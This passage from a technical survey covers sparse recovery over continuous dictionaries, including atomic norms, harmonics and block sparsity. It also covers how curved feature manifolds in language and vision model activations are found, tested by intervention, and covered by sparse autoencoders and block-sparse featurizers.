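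The theorem of Poon and colleagues requires the total noise ‖w‖ to be small. In their scaling, if every measurement has an independent error of fixed size, taking more measurements does not shrink ‖w‖. Butucea, Delmas and colleagues, in *Off-the-grid learning of mixtures from a continuous dictionary*, instead bound the correlation of the noise with the atoms and their derivatives, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for tones. Their estimator minimizes the squared misfit plus an ℓ1 penalty over at most P atoms, whose weights and parameters are all free. P can be arbitrarily large without affecting the error bounds.

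For s true atoms and T samples with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the mean squared error of the estimated signal is, with high probability, at most of order

σ² s log(T) / T.

This is the rate that Tang and colleagues had found for tones, and it is again within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

The bounds on the atoms themselves are weaker. Let κ be the penalty, which is of order σ√(log T / T). Then each of the following is at most of order κs:

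- the errors in the total weight near each true atom, summed over the true atoms,
- the weight of all estimated atoms that are far from every true one, and
- the sum of each nearby estimated atom's weight times its squared arc length from the true atom.

Another bound rules out large weights of opposite sign that cancel near a true atom. None of these bounds determines the number of estimated atoms. Under the third bound, the position error of an atom of fixed weight shrinks only as T^{−1/4}, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it would take sixteen times as many samples. The theorem for tones cited earlier gives an arc-length error that shrinks as n^{−1/2}, so halving it takes four times as many. The general bound is therefore probably pessimistic for well-behaved families.

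All of this assumes a dual certificate exists, and Butucea and colleagues can construct one for a general family only if the atoms are about s apart in arc length. Ten atoms in a row would need a curve about 90 long. For Gaussian spots, a separation of a fixed multiple of the standard deviation is enough, and for exponentials, a fixed ratio between decay rates is enough. The atoms must also have three continuous derivatives in θ.

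### A single circle

The circle a(θ) = u cos θ + v sin θ fails these conditions because its kernel never decays. A better proof would not help, since the sum of any two points on the circle is a multiple of a third. With positive weights c_1 and c_2 and an angle δ between the points, the sum has length

√(c_1² + c_2² + 2c_1c_2 cos δ).

The atomic norm is this length, which is less than c_1 + c_2 for every δ between 0° and 180°. Minimizing the total weight therefore always replaces the pair with one point. (At exactly 180° the weights partly or wholly cancel.) No other method could do better, because a vector r a(φ) also equals the sum of the points at φ − ε and φ + ε, each with weight r/(2 cos ε), for every ε below 90°. Requiring positive weights removed the separation condition for Fourier data, but it does not help here.

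None of the theorems above concerns neural networks, so the following claims about activation space are inferred from the geometry. Suppose a layer stores the hour of the day on such a circle, with 15° for each hour. If it represents 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock at once with equal weight, the result is exactly 6 o'clock with 1.41 times the weight, and no sparse decomposition can recover the two original hours. To keep both hours, the network would have to use another plane, another layer position, or a curve that is not a plain circle.

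Several circles in different planes raise no such problem, but then the continuous parameter hardly matters for recovery. All atoms of one circle that take part in a decomposition add up to a single vector in its plane, and their smallest total weight is the length of that vector. The atomic norm of a whole collection of circles is therefore the smallest value of

‖x_1‖ + ‖x_2‖ + … , with x = x_1 + x_2 + … and x_g in plane g.

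This is a standard penalty for *block sparsity*, which means choosing a few groups of directions and allowing free variation within each. Here each group contains two directions, which span a plane. The penalty selects the planes, and one then reads off the angle within each.

### A circle with harmonics

A closed curve can hold several points at once if it also moves in other planes at multiples of the basic frequency. Take

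a(θ) = Σ r_k (u_k cos kθ + v_k sin kθ), for k = 1, …, m,

with 2m perpendicular directions u_k, v_k and strengths r_k > 0. A sum of up to m points with positive weights then has only one decomposition of this kind. This is a form of the theorem of Carathéodory that underlies the semidefinite program, and a short argument proves it.

Let μ be a set of at most m points t_j with positive weights, and let ν be any other positive measure that produces the same vector. The two measures then agree in harmonics 1 to m, and only their total weights |μ| and |ν| may differ. The product of squared sines from the certificate for positive spikes,

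p(θ) = Π sin²((θ − t_j)/2),

contains no harmonic above m, and its average p_0 is positive. Integrating p against both measures gives

∫ p dν − ∫ p dμ = p_0 (|ν| − |μ|).

The second integral is zero and the first cannot be negative, so |ν| ≥ |μ|. Equality holds only if all of ν's weight is also on the points t_j, and then the weights agree too. So μ is the unique positive solution with the smallest total weight. If ν also consists of at most m points, swapping the two measures in the argument gives |μ| ≥ |ν|, so ν = μ.

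With m = 1 this is the plain circle, where a single point can match the sum of two. With m = 2 and equal strengths, the points at 0° and 90° cancel in the second plane, because 2θ is 0° for one and 180° for the other. A single point at 45° with weight 1.41 matches their sum in the first plane but has length 1.41 r_2 in the second. The second harmonic therefore distinguishes the pair from a single point, and the semidefinite program or Prony's method can find both points.

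The proof assumes no noise, and noise matters a great deal. For equal weights and equal strengths of the two harmonics, the best single point misses the following share of the pair's length:

| Angle between the two points | Share missed by one point |
|---|---|
| 90° | 71% |
| 45° | 13% |
| 20° | 2.3% |

An error of 2.3 per cent in the activation could therefore hide a pair 20° apart. Weak harmonics also help less. If the second harmonic is a tenth as strong as the first, the share at 90° falls from 71 to 10 per cent. If weights can have either sign, the tone problem's limit for opposite spikes also applies, so the convex method can return two points of opposite sign only if they are at least 180°/m apart.

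This suggests, again as an inference, that measuring the harmonics of a feature curve can test whether gridless recovery would help in activation space. If the curve is a plain circle, finding its plane is enough. If it has several strong harmonics, one activation could carry several values of the same quantity. Looking for more than one θ on the curve makes sense only in this second case. Harmonics alone do not prove that the network uses this capacity, since a curve may bend through extra dimensions and still carry one value at a time.

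### When the curve is unknown

So far a(θ) has been given. In a neural network one would have to learn it from many activations, each of the form

x_i = Σ c_ij a(θ_ij),

with everything on the right-hand side unknown. Counting alone does not rule this out. A curve in 100 dimensions with a constant term and three harmonics has 700 coefficients. Each activation with three atoms adds six unknowns and 100 equations, so eight activations already give more equations than unknowns. But the equations are nonlinear, and several different answers can fit them equally well.

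The choice of label θ is the most harmless ambiguity. Using arc length as the label removes most of it, leaving only the starting point and the direction of travel to choose. But arc length depends on how we measure length in activation space, so stretching one coordinate changes it. Limiting the number of harmonics also restricts the choice of label, because most changes of label introduce new harmonics.

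Weights and shape are harder to separate. Every nonzero vector in a plane is a positive multiple of some point on a circle around the origin, and the same is true for an ellipse or a square around the origin. If the weights are free, activations that fill a plane are therefore consistent with any of these curves. Requiring all atoms to have length one selects the circle, but only by convention. Identifying the shape from the data requires some knowledge of the weights, for instance that they are nearly constant across inputs.

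The curve can also represent separate features as if they were one. Suppose two unrelated features have perpendicular directions u and v and nonnegative weights c_1 and c_2. A quarter circle from u to v can represent every activation with a single atom of weight √(c_1² + c_2²), which is never more than c_1 + c_2. The curve therefore does at least as well on both sparsity and total weight, even though the features are separate. The same happens with any larger dictionary, since adding atoms can never raise the atomic norm. A long enough curve passes close to the direction of every recorded activation, so each activation needs only one atom. Preventing this requires a penalty on the curve's length or harmonics, and the strength of that penalty will partly determine whether the method finds one curved feature or two straight ones. How often activations fall between u and v is better evidence,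 as with the three directions at 120° in the background section.

Each recovery theorem in this section assumes a known family of atoms, so none of them addresses these ambiguities. This is true even when the atoms are parts of a neural network. Najaf and Ongie (2025), in *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations*, study a network with one hidden layer that represents an image as a function of position. Each hidden unit contributes b [w·γ(z)]_+, where z is the position, γ a fixed list of sines and cosines, w a weight vector, b an output weight and [·]_+ the operation that sets negative values to zero. The atoms are the units with ‖w‖ = 1, so the parameter w can be any point on the unit sphere.

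Training here minimizes the sum of ½(b² + η(w)²) over the units, where η generalizes the length of w, while requiring the network to match the measured Fourier coefficients of the image. Doubling w and halving b leaves a unit's output unchanged, and the best such rescaling reduces its penalty to |b| η(w), so the total becomes a weighted ℓ1 norm of the output weights. If the network has at least as many units as there are measured coefficients, and γ includes the basic frequencies, this nonconvex problem has the same minimum value as a convex problem over measures on the sphere.

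Najaf and Ongie prove that with enough low-frequency coefficients and suitable choices of η, an image made by one such unit is the unique optimum. They extend the result to several units under stricter assumptions about γ. The theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the optimum. The architecture also fixes the family [w·γ(z)]_+, so training only has to select points in it. Learning a feature curve from activations would require estimating the family as well.

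## From 2023: curved features in neural networks and how lists of atoms cover them

The recovery theorems in the previous sections assume a known curve of atoms. For a neural network, researchers first have to establish that a curve exists. They usually choose a quantity, such as the day of the week, feed the network sentences with different values of it, and look at how the resulting activations are arranged.

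### Loops and curves in projections

The earliest examples were circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) traces to papers from 2022 and 2023. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) then used SAEs to search language models for features that need more than one dimension, and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

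Modell and colleagues give a general account of such shapes. They write an activation as

x = Σ ρ_f v_f,

where ρ_f ≥ 0 is the strength of feature f and v_f is a direction of length one in that feature's own subspace. Each feature also has a value, such as a hue or a date. Their first hypothesis is that v_f depends continuously on this value and that different values have different directions. With c for ρ and a(θ) for v, this is a continuous dictionary that allows at most one atom from each curve. If the values form a circle, the directions form a closed loop, and if there are only seven values, the directions are seven separate points.

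Three-dimensional projections of real data fit this picture. An OpenAI embedding model places colour names roughly on a loop, in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 lie on an open curve, and the rank correlation between a year and its position along the curve exceeds 0.99. None of the shapes is a plain circle or a straight line. Even the weekday and month circles of Engels and colleagues bend in a third direction, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

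Bends in further dimensions could let a curve represent several values at once, as the previous section showed. Modell and colleagues suggest a different use, which is to let a linear map compute many more functions of θ from the curve. From a plain circle, a linear map can compute only linear combinations of cos θ and sin θ.

Their second hypothesis is that the cosine similarity between the directions for two nearby values depends only on the distance between those values. They prove that arc length along the curve is then proportional to distance in the feature. If the hypothesis holds when the feature is the year, equal lengths of the curve correspond to equal spans of time. Arc length, which the previous section used to measure separation, would then also be the natural label for the atoms.

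But a projection depends on several choices. For the years, Modell and colleagues picked out the relevant tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), extracted the feature with an SAE, scaled every vector to length one and kept the three directions of largest variance. The result shows that the activations lie in order, but not whether the network uses that order.

### Changing the position on the curve

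One can test whether a network uses a curve by moving an activation along it and observing the output. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for modular addition with days and months. They believe this was the first causal evidence for a circular representation in a language model.

The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to compute the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions capture 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, which trace a twisting curve. A linear readout still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so accurate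 linear prediction does not prove that a quantity lies on a straight line.

Two interventions tested this six-dimensional subspace:

- Setting the activation's component in the subspace to zero had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.
- In a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and a limit of 50, subtracting the average vector for the actual count and adding the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough.

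Gurnee and colleagues also found how the model uses the curve. The line width has its own curve, and certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so that the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between points on the two curves from about 0.25 to close to 1. A single linear map thus compares the count with the limit for every line width.

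The curve resembles the circle with harmonics from the previous section. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, but as the counts move further apart, their vectors point partly in opposite directions and then become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing* and reproduce it in a toy model. They start with 150 vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and keep the five directions of largest variance. By symmetry, these directions are a constant and the sines and cosines of θ and 2θ. The missing high frequencies therefore cause the ringing, just as they cause the side lobes of a tone's correlation kernel.

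A token has only one position in its line, so there is only one count to recover. Here the extra dimensions provide resolution by keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable without giving the vectors very large norms.

### Are there values between the days?

Character counts are whole numbers, so these interventions establish an ordered curve of 150 values but provide little evidence about the points in between. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate points in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an activation at layer 19 in small steps from one average to the next, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

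A smooth response does not prove that the points in between have a meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. They fitted a closed curve through the seven weekday averages and moved activations along it in equal steps. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, each step had a small effect on later layers and the output near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the response resembled a staircase. At layer 28, close to the output, the response was smoother. The experiment at layer 19 is therefore compatible with a staircase response at an earlier layer.

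Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that occupy the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Time of day was an obvious candidate because Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. In sentences that name a clock time and a day, later hours moved the activation towards the next day by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring weekdays are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, but moving it equally far in the direction that separates late hours from early ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, weekday activations also formed seven clusters with little in between.

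This result covers one concept in three fairly small models, and it does not carry over to years or counts, which have many more values. For weekdays, though, it changes which dictionary is appropriate, because if only seven directions occur, a list of seven atoms is complete and no true value can be off-grid.

### One point from each manifold

Bhalla and colleagues propose a model for layers that contain many curved features. A *feature manifold* is a curve or low-dimensional surface along which a represented quantity varies. In their *additive mixture of manifolds*, an activation is

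x = Σ f_i(m_i), summed over the few active manifolds,

where m_i is a point on manifold i and f_i places it in activation space. Each active manifold contributes exactly one point. A sentence about a cold Tuesday would add one point from the temperature manifold to one from the weekday manifold. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the usual sum of fixed directions.

Since the model never places two spikes on the same curve, the remaining difficulty is to tell the contributions of different manifolds apart.

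Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define their terms and do not claim that networks satisfy it. They call their central term, "manifold", partly convention and "partly hope". In their experiments it refers to curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. They write that whether these structures are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense is an open problem.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

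A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the subspace it spans. One number gives a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so a linear dictionary needs two directions to span it. An SAE *captures* a manifold if one fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more atoms than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

With more atoms than that, the SAE can use different atoms for different stretches, which is called *tiling*. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution.

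| Regime | Number of atoms for the manifold | Which of them are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most the dimension of its subspace | All of them, at every point |
| Shattering | Many more | Almost none, since each has its own stretch |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping groups that change along the manifold |

Their theorem on capture concerns a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace. Suppose that k atoms of the dictionary span this subspace and that the coherence of the dictionary satisfies

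μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ, an idealized decoder captures it with an error of order λ. This holds under a rearranged form of Tropp's condition, which requires μ below 0.09 for a six-dimensional subspace like that of the character counts.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains suitable atoms and does not show that training would produce them. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and refits all the weights. Those weights can be negative, but an SAE's cannot. With nonnegative weights, two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of a circle around the origin. To reach the whole circle with perpendicular axes, the SAE needs each atom and its opposite. The inner product of such a pair is −1, so the coherence is 1, which violates the theorem's condition. The theorem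 therefore describes what an ideal decoder could do with a good dictionary, and the performance of real SAEs has to be measured.

### From synthetic manifolds to Llama

The first measurements used synthetic data built from known manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues took six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at a time.

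How the SAE represented the manifolds depended on the number of active atoms. With very few, unrelated manifolds shared the same atoms. At intermediate values, compact groups of atoms spanned the individual manifolds, and at high values the SAE used many redundant atoms for each point. In the main results, capture was best near four active atoms, which is hard to reconcile with a simple count. The eight shapes need about 2.6 dimensions each on average, so a sum of four shapes would need ten or eleven active atoms. A second analysis, which grouped atoms by their joint activity, found the clearest groups at about 8 to 16 active atoms, much closer to the expected ten or eleven.

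The test is also easy in one respect, because the subspaces of all 48 manifolds have about 126 dimensions in total and so nearly fit into the space without overlapping. A language model may have far more features than dimensions.

For the realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. For each known manifold, such as temperature, colour or year, they chose the most useful atoms one by one and measured how much of the manifold's variance these explained. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They give no exact number for this test, but say the support of a diluted manifold is often ten times its dimension. The SAEs in the main analysis still reconstructed the activations well,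 explaining more than 85 per cent of the overall variance.

Many individual atoms responded to a limited stretch of a manifold, and their responses overlapped. For calendar years, however, most SAEs also learned atoms that respond to the last digit, and so are active for one year in every ten. These atoms do not cover a continuous stretch of the timeline, so "tiling" only roughly describes what the SAEs learned.

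Atoms from different SAEs matched each other poorly. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared only how the SAEs encode the points of one manifold, the agreement was strong. Many different sets of atoms can cover the same curve, which would explain why two training runs can produce different lists of features from the same activations.

Atoms that belong together can be found afterwards, at least in part. Grouping them by cosine similarity can miss the connection, because directions on opposite sides of a circle are not similar. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an *Ising model*, which gives each pair of atoms a positive coupling if they tend to be active together and a negative one if they exclude each other, after accounting for all other atoms. Atoms linked by strong couplings of either sign form a group. The method recovered temperature, colour and political bias in Llama, and found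 a group that encodes measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because many atoms respond to several things at once, and they call for methods that learn whole geometric objects. Some such methods choose blocks of directions instead of single atoms.

### Why tiling pays

An SAE tiles because tiling improves its training objective, and the atomic norm shows how much it can gain. A point between two neighbouring atoms on the unit circle is a positive combination of both, with weights that add up to slightly more than one. With n evenly spaced atoms, the total weight needed, averaged over the circle, is tan(π/n)/(π/n).

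| Atoms on the circle | Average total weight |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The limit is 1, the atomic norm for the continuous circle. Each doubling of the number of atoms removes about three quarters of the remaining excess, so an ℓ1 penalty always favours more atoms, though by less each time.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this behaviour in trained SAEs. They trained SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty on points from a circle of radius one. As they added atoms, each atom became active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until it levelled off after dozens of atoms.

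Their worry is that these atoms are then missing elsewhere. To study this, they treat training as the division of N atoms among features. If feature i occurs with frequency p_i and gets n_i atoms, the total loss is

Σ p_i L_i(n_i).

This assumes that each atom serves one feature and that the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is not true in practice. One atom is enough for a feature with a single direction, and a second would not reduce the loss further. For a manifold, each added atom may keep reducing the loss, and if the manifold is common enough, its hundredth atom can reduce the total loss more than the first atom for a rare feature.

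Suppose that the frequencies fall as i^{−(1+α)} and the loss on each feature falls as n^{−β}. The outcome then depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is larger than α, the number of features that receive an atom grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^{(1+β)/(1+α)}, so the share of atoms that find new features goes to zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms finds only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and every other feature had one direction, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

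Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, they measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms. When the length varied between 0.5 and 2, adding atoms stopped reducing the loss at about two per dimension, enough for a positive and a negative atom on each axis. They consider varying length more realistic, and this result the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

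The encoder's threshold is a plausible reason for the difference. An atom becomes active when the activation's component along one direction exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.94, an activation of length 1 must lie within 20° of that direction to make the atom active. An activation of length 2 can lie up to 62° away, and one of length 0.9 never makes the atom active. A tiling that works at one length therefore fails at another. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest atoms avoid part of this problem, because doubling an activation does not change which atoms rank highest if the encoder has no offsets.

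Evidence about α is weak. Michaud and colleagues ranked the atoms of two SAEs for Gemma 2 by how often they are active and found that the frequencies fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. The frequencies of learned atoms may also differ from those of the true features.

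They also looked for atoms crowded along a curve, which would have near-duplicates in the dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few atoms had a very similar neighbour. In one SAE they examined the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and the neighbour in each pair was never active. An SAE for the image network Inception-v1 had many close pairs, though some may simply be duplicates.

The Llama results are consistent with this. Using tens of atoms for a manifold with a few dimensions is dilution, but it would take thousands of such manifolds to fill a large part of a 65,536-atom dictionary.

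### Curvature and the size of the dictionary

If curved features are hard to cover with fixed directions, layers with more curvature should benefit less from larger dictionaries. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on 844 published SAEs for all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted each layer's error as a power of the number of atoms and compared the exponent with the geometry of the layer's activations. Layers with higher curvature and higher intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the data vary locally) had smaller exponents.

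In the 9B model, curvature alone predicted the exponent of layers left out of the fit with an R² of 0.87. But geometry changes gradually with depth, and any quantity that changes gradually with depth could appear to explain the exponent. Zaher and colleagues therefore repeated the test leaving out whole blocks of neighbouring layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together still reached an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than every formula based on depth alone.

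An experiment with 150 synthetic manifolds separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature. For all but the lowest dimensions, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mainly determined how much error was left at the largest dictionary size, 4,096 atoms. SAEs reconstructed exactly flat controls almost perfectly. The proposed explanation is that a few directions span only a flat piece, and the manifold bends away from it. The same problem limited the tangent methods of 2010 and 2011.

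However, the link to feature manifolds is indirect, because Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of all activations at a layer, which combine many features. Even straight features, by switching on and off, produce a cloud of activations made of flat pieces joined at angles. A method that compares a neighbourhood with its best-fitting plane could register these joints as curvature. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes. Only six layers had enough sizes to estimate the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary, and at those layers this error rose with curvature and dimension, as expected.

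### Ten directions for 150 counts

The character-count curve is the best argument for keeping a list of atoms. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and found ten learned features that respond to the number of characters in the line. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and their relative strength indicates where the count falls between them.

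These ten directions reconstruct the 150 average activations closely, with mild kinks near the directions. Capturing the six-dimensional subspace would take at least six atoms, and more with nonnegative weights, so ten is not excessive. A coordinate system for the subspace would also use six numbers at every count, while the list uses two or three. Finer resolution might not help much, since trained readouts of the count were off by about five characters on average.

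Two active neighbours are also what ℓ1 minimization on a fine grid returns for a single off-grid spike. The comparison is only an analogy, which Gurnee and colleagues do not draw, and it breaks down in several places:

- A grid is fixed in advance, while training chose these directions and spaced them more widely at high counts.
- The encoder is not an ℓ1 solver and computes every feature separately.
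- On a fine grid, the pair is a by-product that obscures a single spike between two nearly identical atoms. The count features lie many characters apart, and their overlap is what makes interpolation possible.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the counting without features and made little progress, because they did not know which quantities to look for or at which tokens. Using the features, they found the character count, the line width and the heads that compare the two. The curve then gave a much shorter description, in which one rotation replaces many separate interactions between features. They call the extra effort of working with the list of features a "complexity tax". But they had to know the count for every token to draw the curve, so for a quantity that nobody has thought to label, researchers may have only the list to start from.

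## From 2025: fitting subspaces and curves instead of single directions

A list of fixed directions can cover a curved feature, but it needs several entries to represent one quantity. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use larger building blocks instead. Most learn a subspace for each feature without assuming what shape the feature has inside it. This approach is closely related to the atomic norm, but it uses less information than a known curve would provide.

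### Subspaces as a continuous dictionary

For circles in different planes, the atomic norm is the smallest total length of the components in those planes. The same argument works for subspaces of any dimension. Let V_1, …, V_G be subspaces of activation space, and let the atoms be all vectors of length one in any of them. Take any decomposition of x with positive weights, and add up the weighted atoms from each subspace V_g to get a vector x_g. By the triangle inequality, the length of x_g is at most the total weight of these atoms. A single atom along x_g needs only the weight ‖x_g‖, so the best decomposition uses at most one atom per subspace, and

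‖x‖_A = min { ‖x_1‖ + … + ‖x_G‖ : x = x_1 + … + x_G, with x_g in V_g }.

Let the columns of D_g be perpendicular unit vectors that span V_g. Then x_g = D_g z_g for a short list of coordinates z_g, and ‖x_g‖ = ‖z_g‖. The atomic norm is therefore the smallest value of Σ ‖z_g‖, a sum statisticians call the *group lasso* penalty.

The dual norm of a vector q is the length of its longest projection onto any of the subspaces, so checking a dual certificate means comparing G projection lengths with 1. For tones, this check had to cover every θ and required a semidefinite program.

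Unlike the ℓ1 norm, the block norm does not depend on the choice of axes within a subspace. In a plane with two perpendicular atoms and their negatives, the ℓ1 norm of a point on the unit circle varies between 1 and 1.41. The block norm is 1 everywhere on the circle, so tiling the plane with extra directions would not lower it.

Block sparsity thus already uses a continuous dictionary, but a very permissive one. Each b-dimensional block includes every point on a sphere, even though the feature may occupy only a curve on that sphere.

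### What a known curve would add

Suppose a feature follows the curve

a(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2

inside a four-dimensional block. The points at 0° and 90° add up to (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, which also has length one. Its block norm is 1, the same as for a single point on the curve. If the only atoms are the points of the curve and the weights are positive, its atomic norm is 2, and the only optimal decomposition consists of the points at 0° and 90°. The curve reveals that two values are present, while the block norm does not.

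Knowing the curve also helps remove noise. Projecting an activation onto a six-dimensional block keeps the noise in all six directions. If the noise is small, fitting one point of a known curve with a free weight keeps only the noise in two directions, along the curve and along the point's own direction. If the noise is also equally strong in all directions, the fit keeps a third of the noise power that the projection keeps.

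Known curves could also allow more features to be active at once than subspaces do. A block decomposition is unique only if the active subspaces are linearly independent, so at most 48 blocks of 16 dimensions can be active in a layer with 768 dimensions. A point on a known curve has two unknowns, its weight and its θ, so counting unknowns alone would allow 384 active features.

Storing the curves would take almost no extra space. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, a six-dimensional subspace takes 24,540 numbers to describe, and a curve with three harmonics takes 24,576. Curves are hard to fit, however, because each activation depends nonlinearly on its θ, and different combinations of weights and curve shapes can explain the same activations. Block methods avoid both problems because they don't specify a shape within the subspace.

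### Three block-sparse featurizers

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) developed three such methods and applied them to image models. It starts from the additive mixture of manifolds and also assumes that each manifold spans a low-dimensional subspace.

Their case for block sparsity is Bayesian. Each block is active with probability π, and the coordinates of an active block are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius R. The activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable coordinates then minimize

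½ ‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks),

where λ = σ² log(vol(R)(1 − π)/π) and vol(R) is the volume of the ball. The uniform distribution leaves the position within an active block unpenalized. Replacing it with a density that falls exponentially with the length of z_g gives the group lasso penalty. The derivation supports the form of the penalty more than the value of λ, which changes with the units of z.

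Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, so the three methods approximate it. They all reconstruct the activation as Σ D_g z_g and differ in how they compute the coordinates:

- The *vanilla* version applies a linear map to the activation, keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g and sets the others to zero.
- The *Grassmannian* version also keeps the k longest blocks, but the directions within each block must be perpendicular and of length one. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder times one learned number, so z_g is a scaled projection of the activation onto the block.
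- The *Group Lasso* version shortens every block by a learned threshold τ_g, so that z_g becomes max(1 − τ_g/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g. Training adds a penalty on Σ ‖z_g‖.

The Group Lasso version comes closest to minimizing an atomic norm. For a single block with perpendicular directions, the shortening step gives the exact solution of the penalized problem. Overlapping blocks require many steps, each with an updated residual, but the featurizer takes only one. An ordinary SAE differs from an ℓ1 solver in the same way.

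All three versions allow coordinates of either sign, so a two-dimensional block covers its whole plane.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic activations with 128 dimensions. They placed 128 features in random subspaces, half of them single directions and half manifolds such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen features, without noise.

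For each feature, they picked the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. The ordinary SAE could use as many atoms as the feature's subspace had dimensions. The table gives the average R².

| Method | As published | After changes by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 | – |
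| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE and the mixture of factor analyzers are 2026 methods for language models. In SMixAE, each "expert" compresses the activation to a few numbers, and the method keeps the experts with the largest outputs. The published version dampens negative values before the compression. Fel and colleagues removed this step and selected the experts separately for each activation, which makes the method resemble their vanilla version.

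A *mixture of factor analyzers* assumes that each activation comes from a single region,

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise,

where μ_c is the centre of region c and the columns of W_c are its main directions. The fitted model estimates how probable each region is for a given activation and reconstructs the activation as an average weighted by these probabilities. But an average of regions is not a sum of features. Representing every choice of four features out of 128 would take more than ten million regions. When Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but combined several of them by least squares, the method did much better. They call this change a heuristic, because it abandons the assumption behind the model. The original score of 0.38 is weak evidence against the mixture as a model of real activations, since the synthetic data violate its central assumption by construction.

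The test is demanding because the subspaces have about 240 dimensions in total, nearly twice as many as the space, so they must overlap. In other respects it favours the block-sparse methods. The data follow the model these methods assume, every manifold is centred on the origin, and no manifold needs more than three dimensions. Each method's score is also its best result over a range of settings. The vanilla version did best with four active blocks, the true number of active features, but this number is unknown for a real layer. The score also does not measure whether a method has found a curve, because a block that contains the plane of a circle scores as well as one that also identifies the circle.

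### How many dimensions a visual concept has

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Fel and colleagues compared methods by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary.

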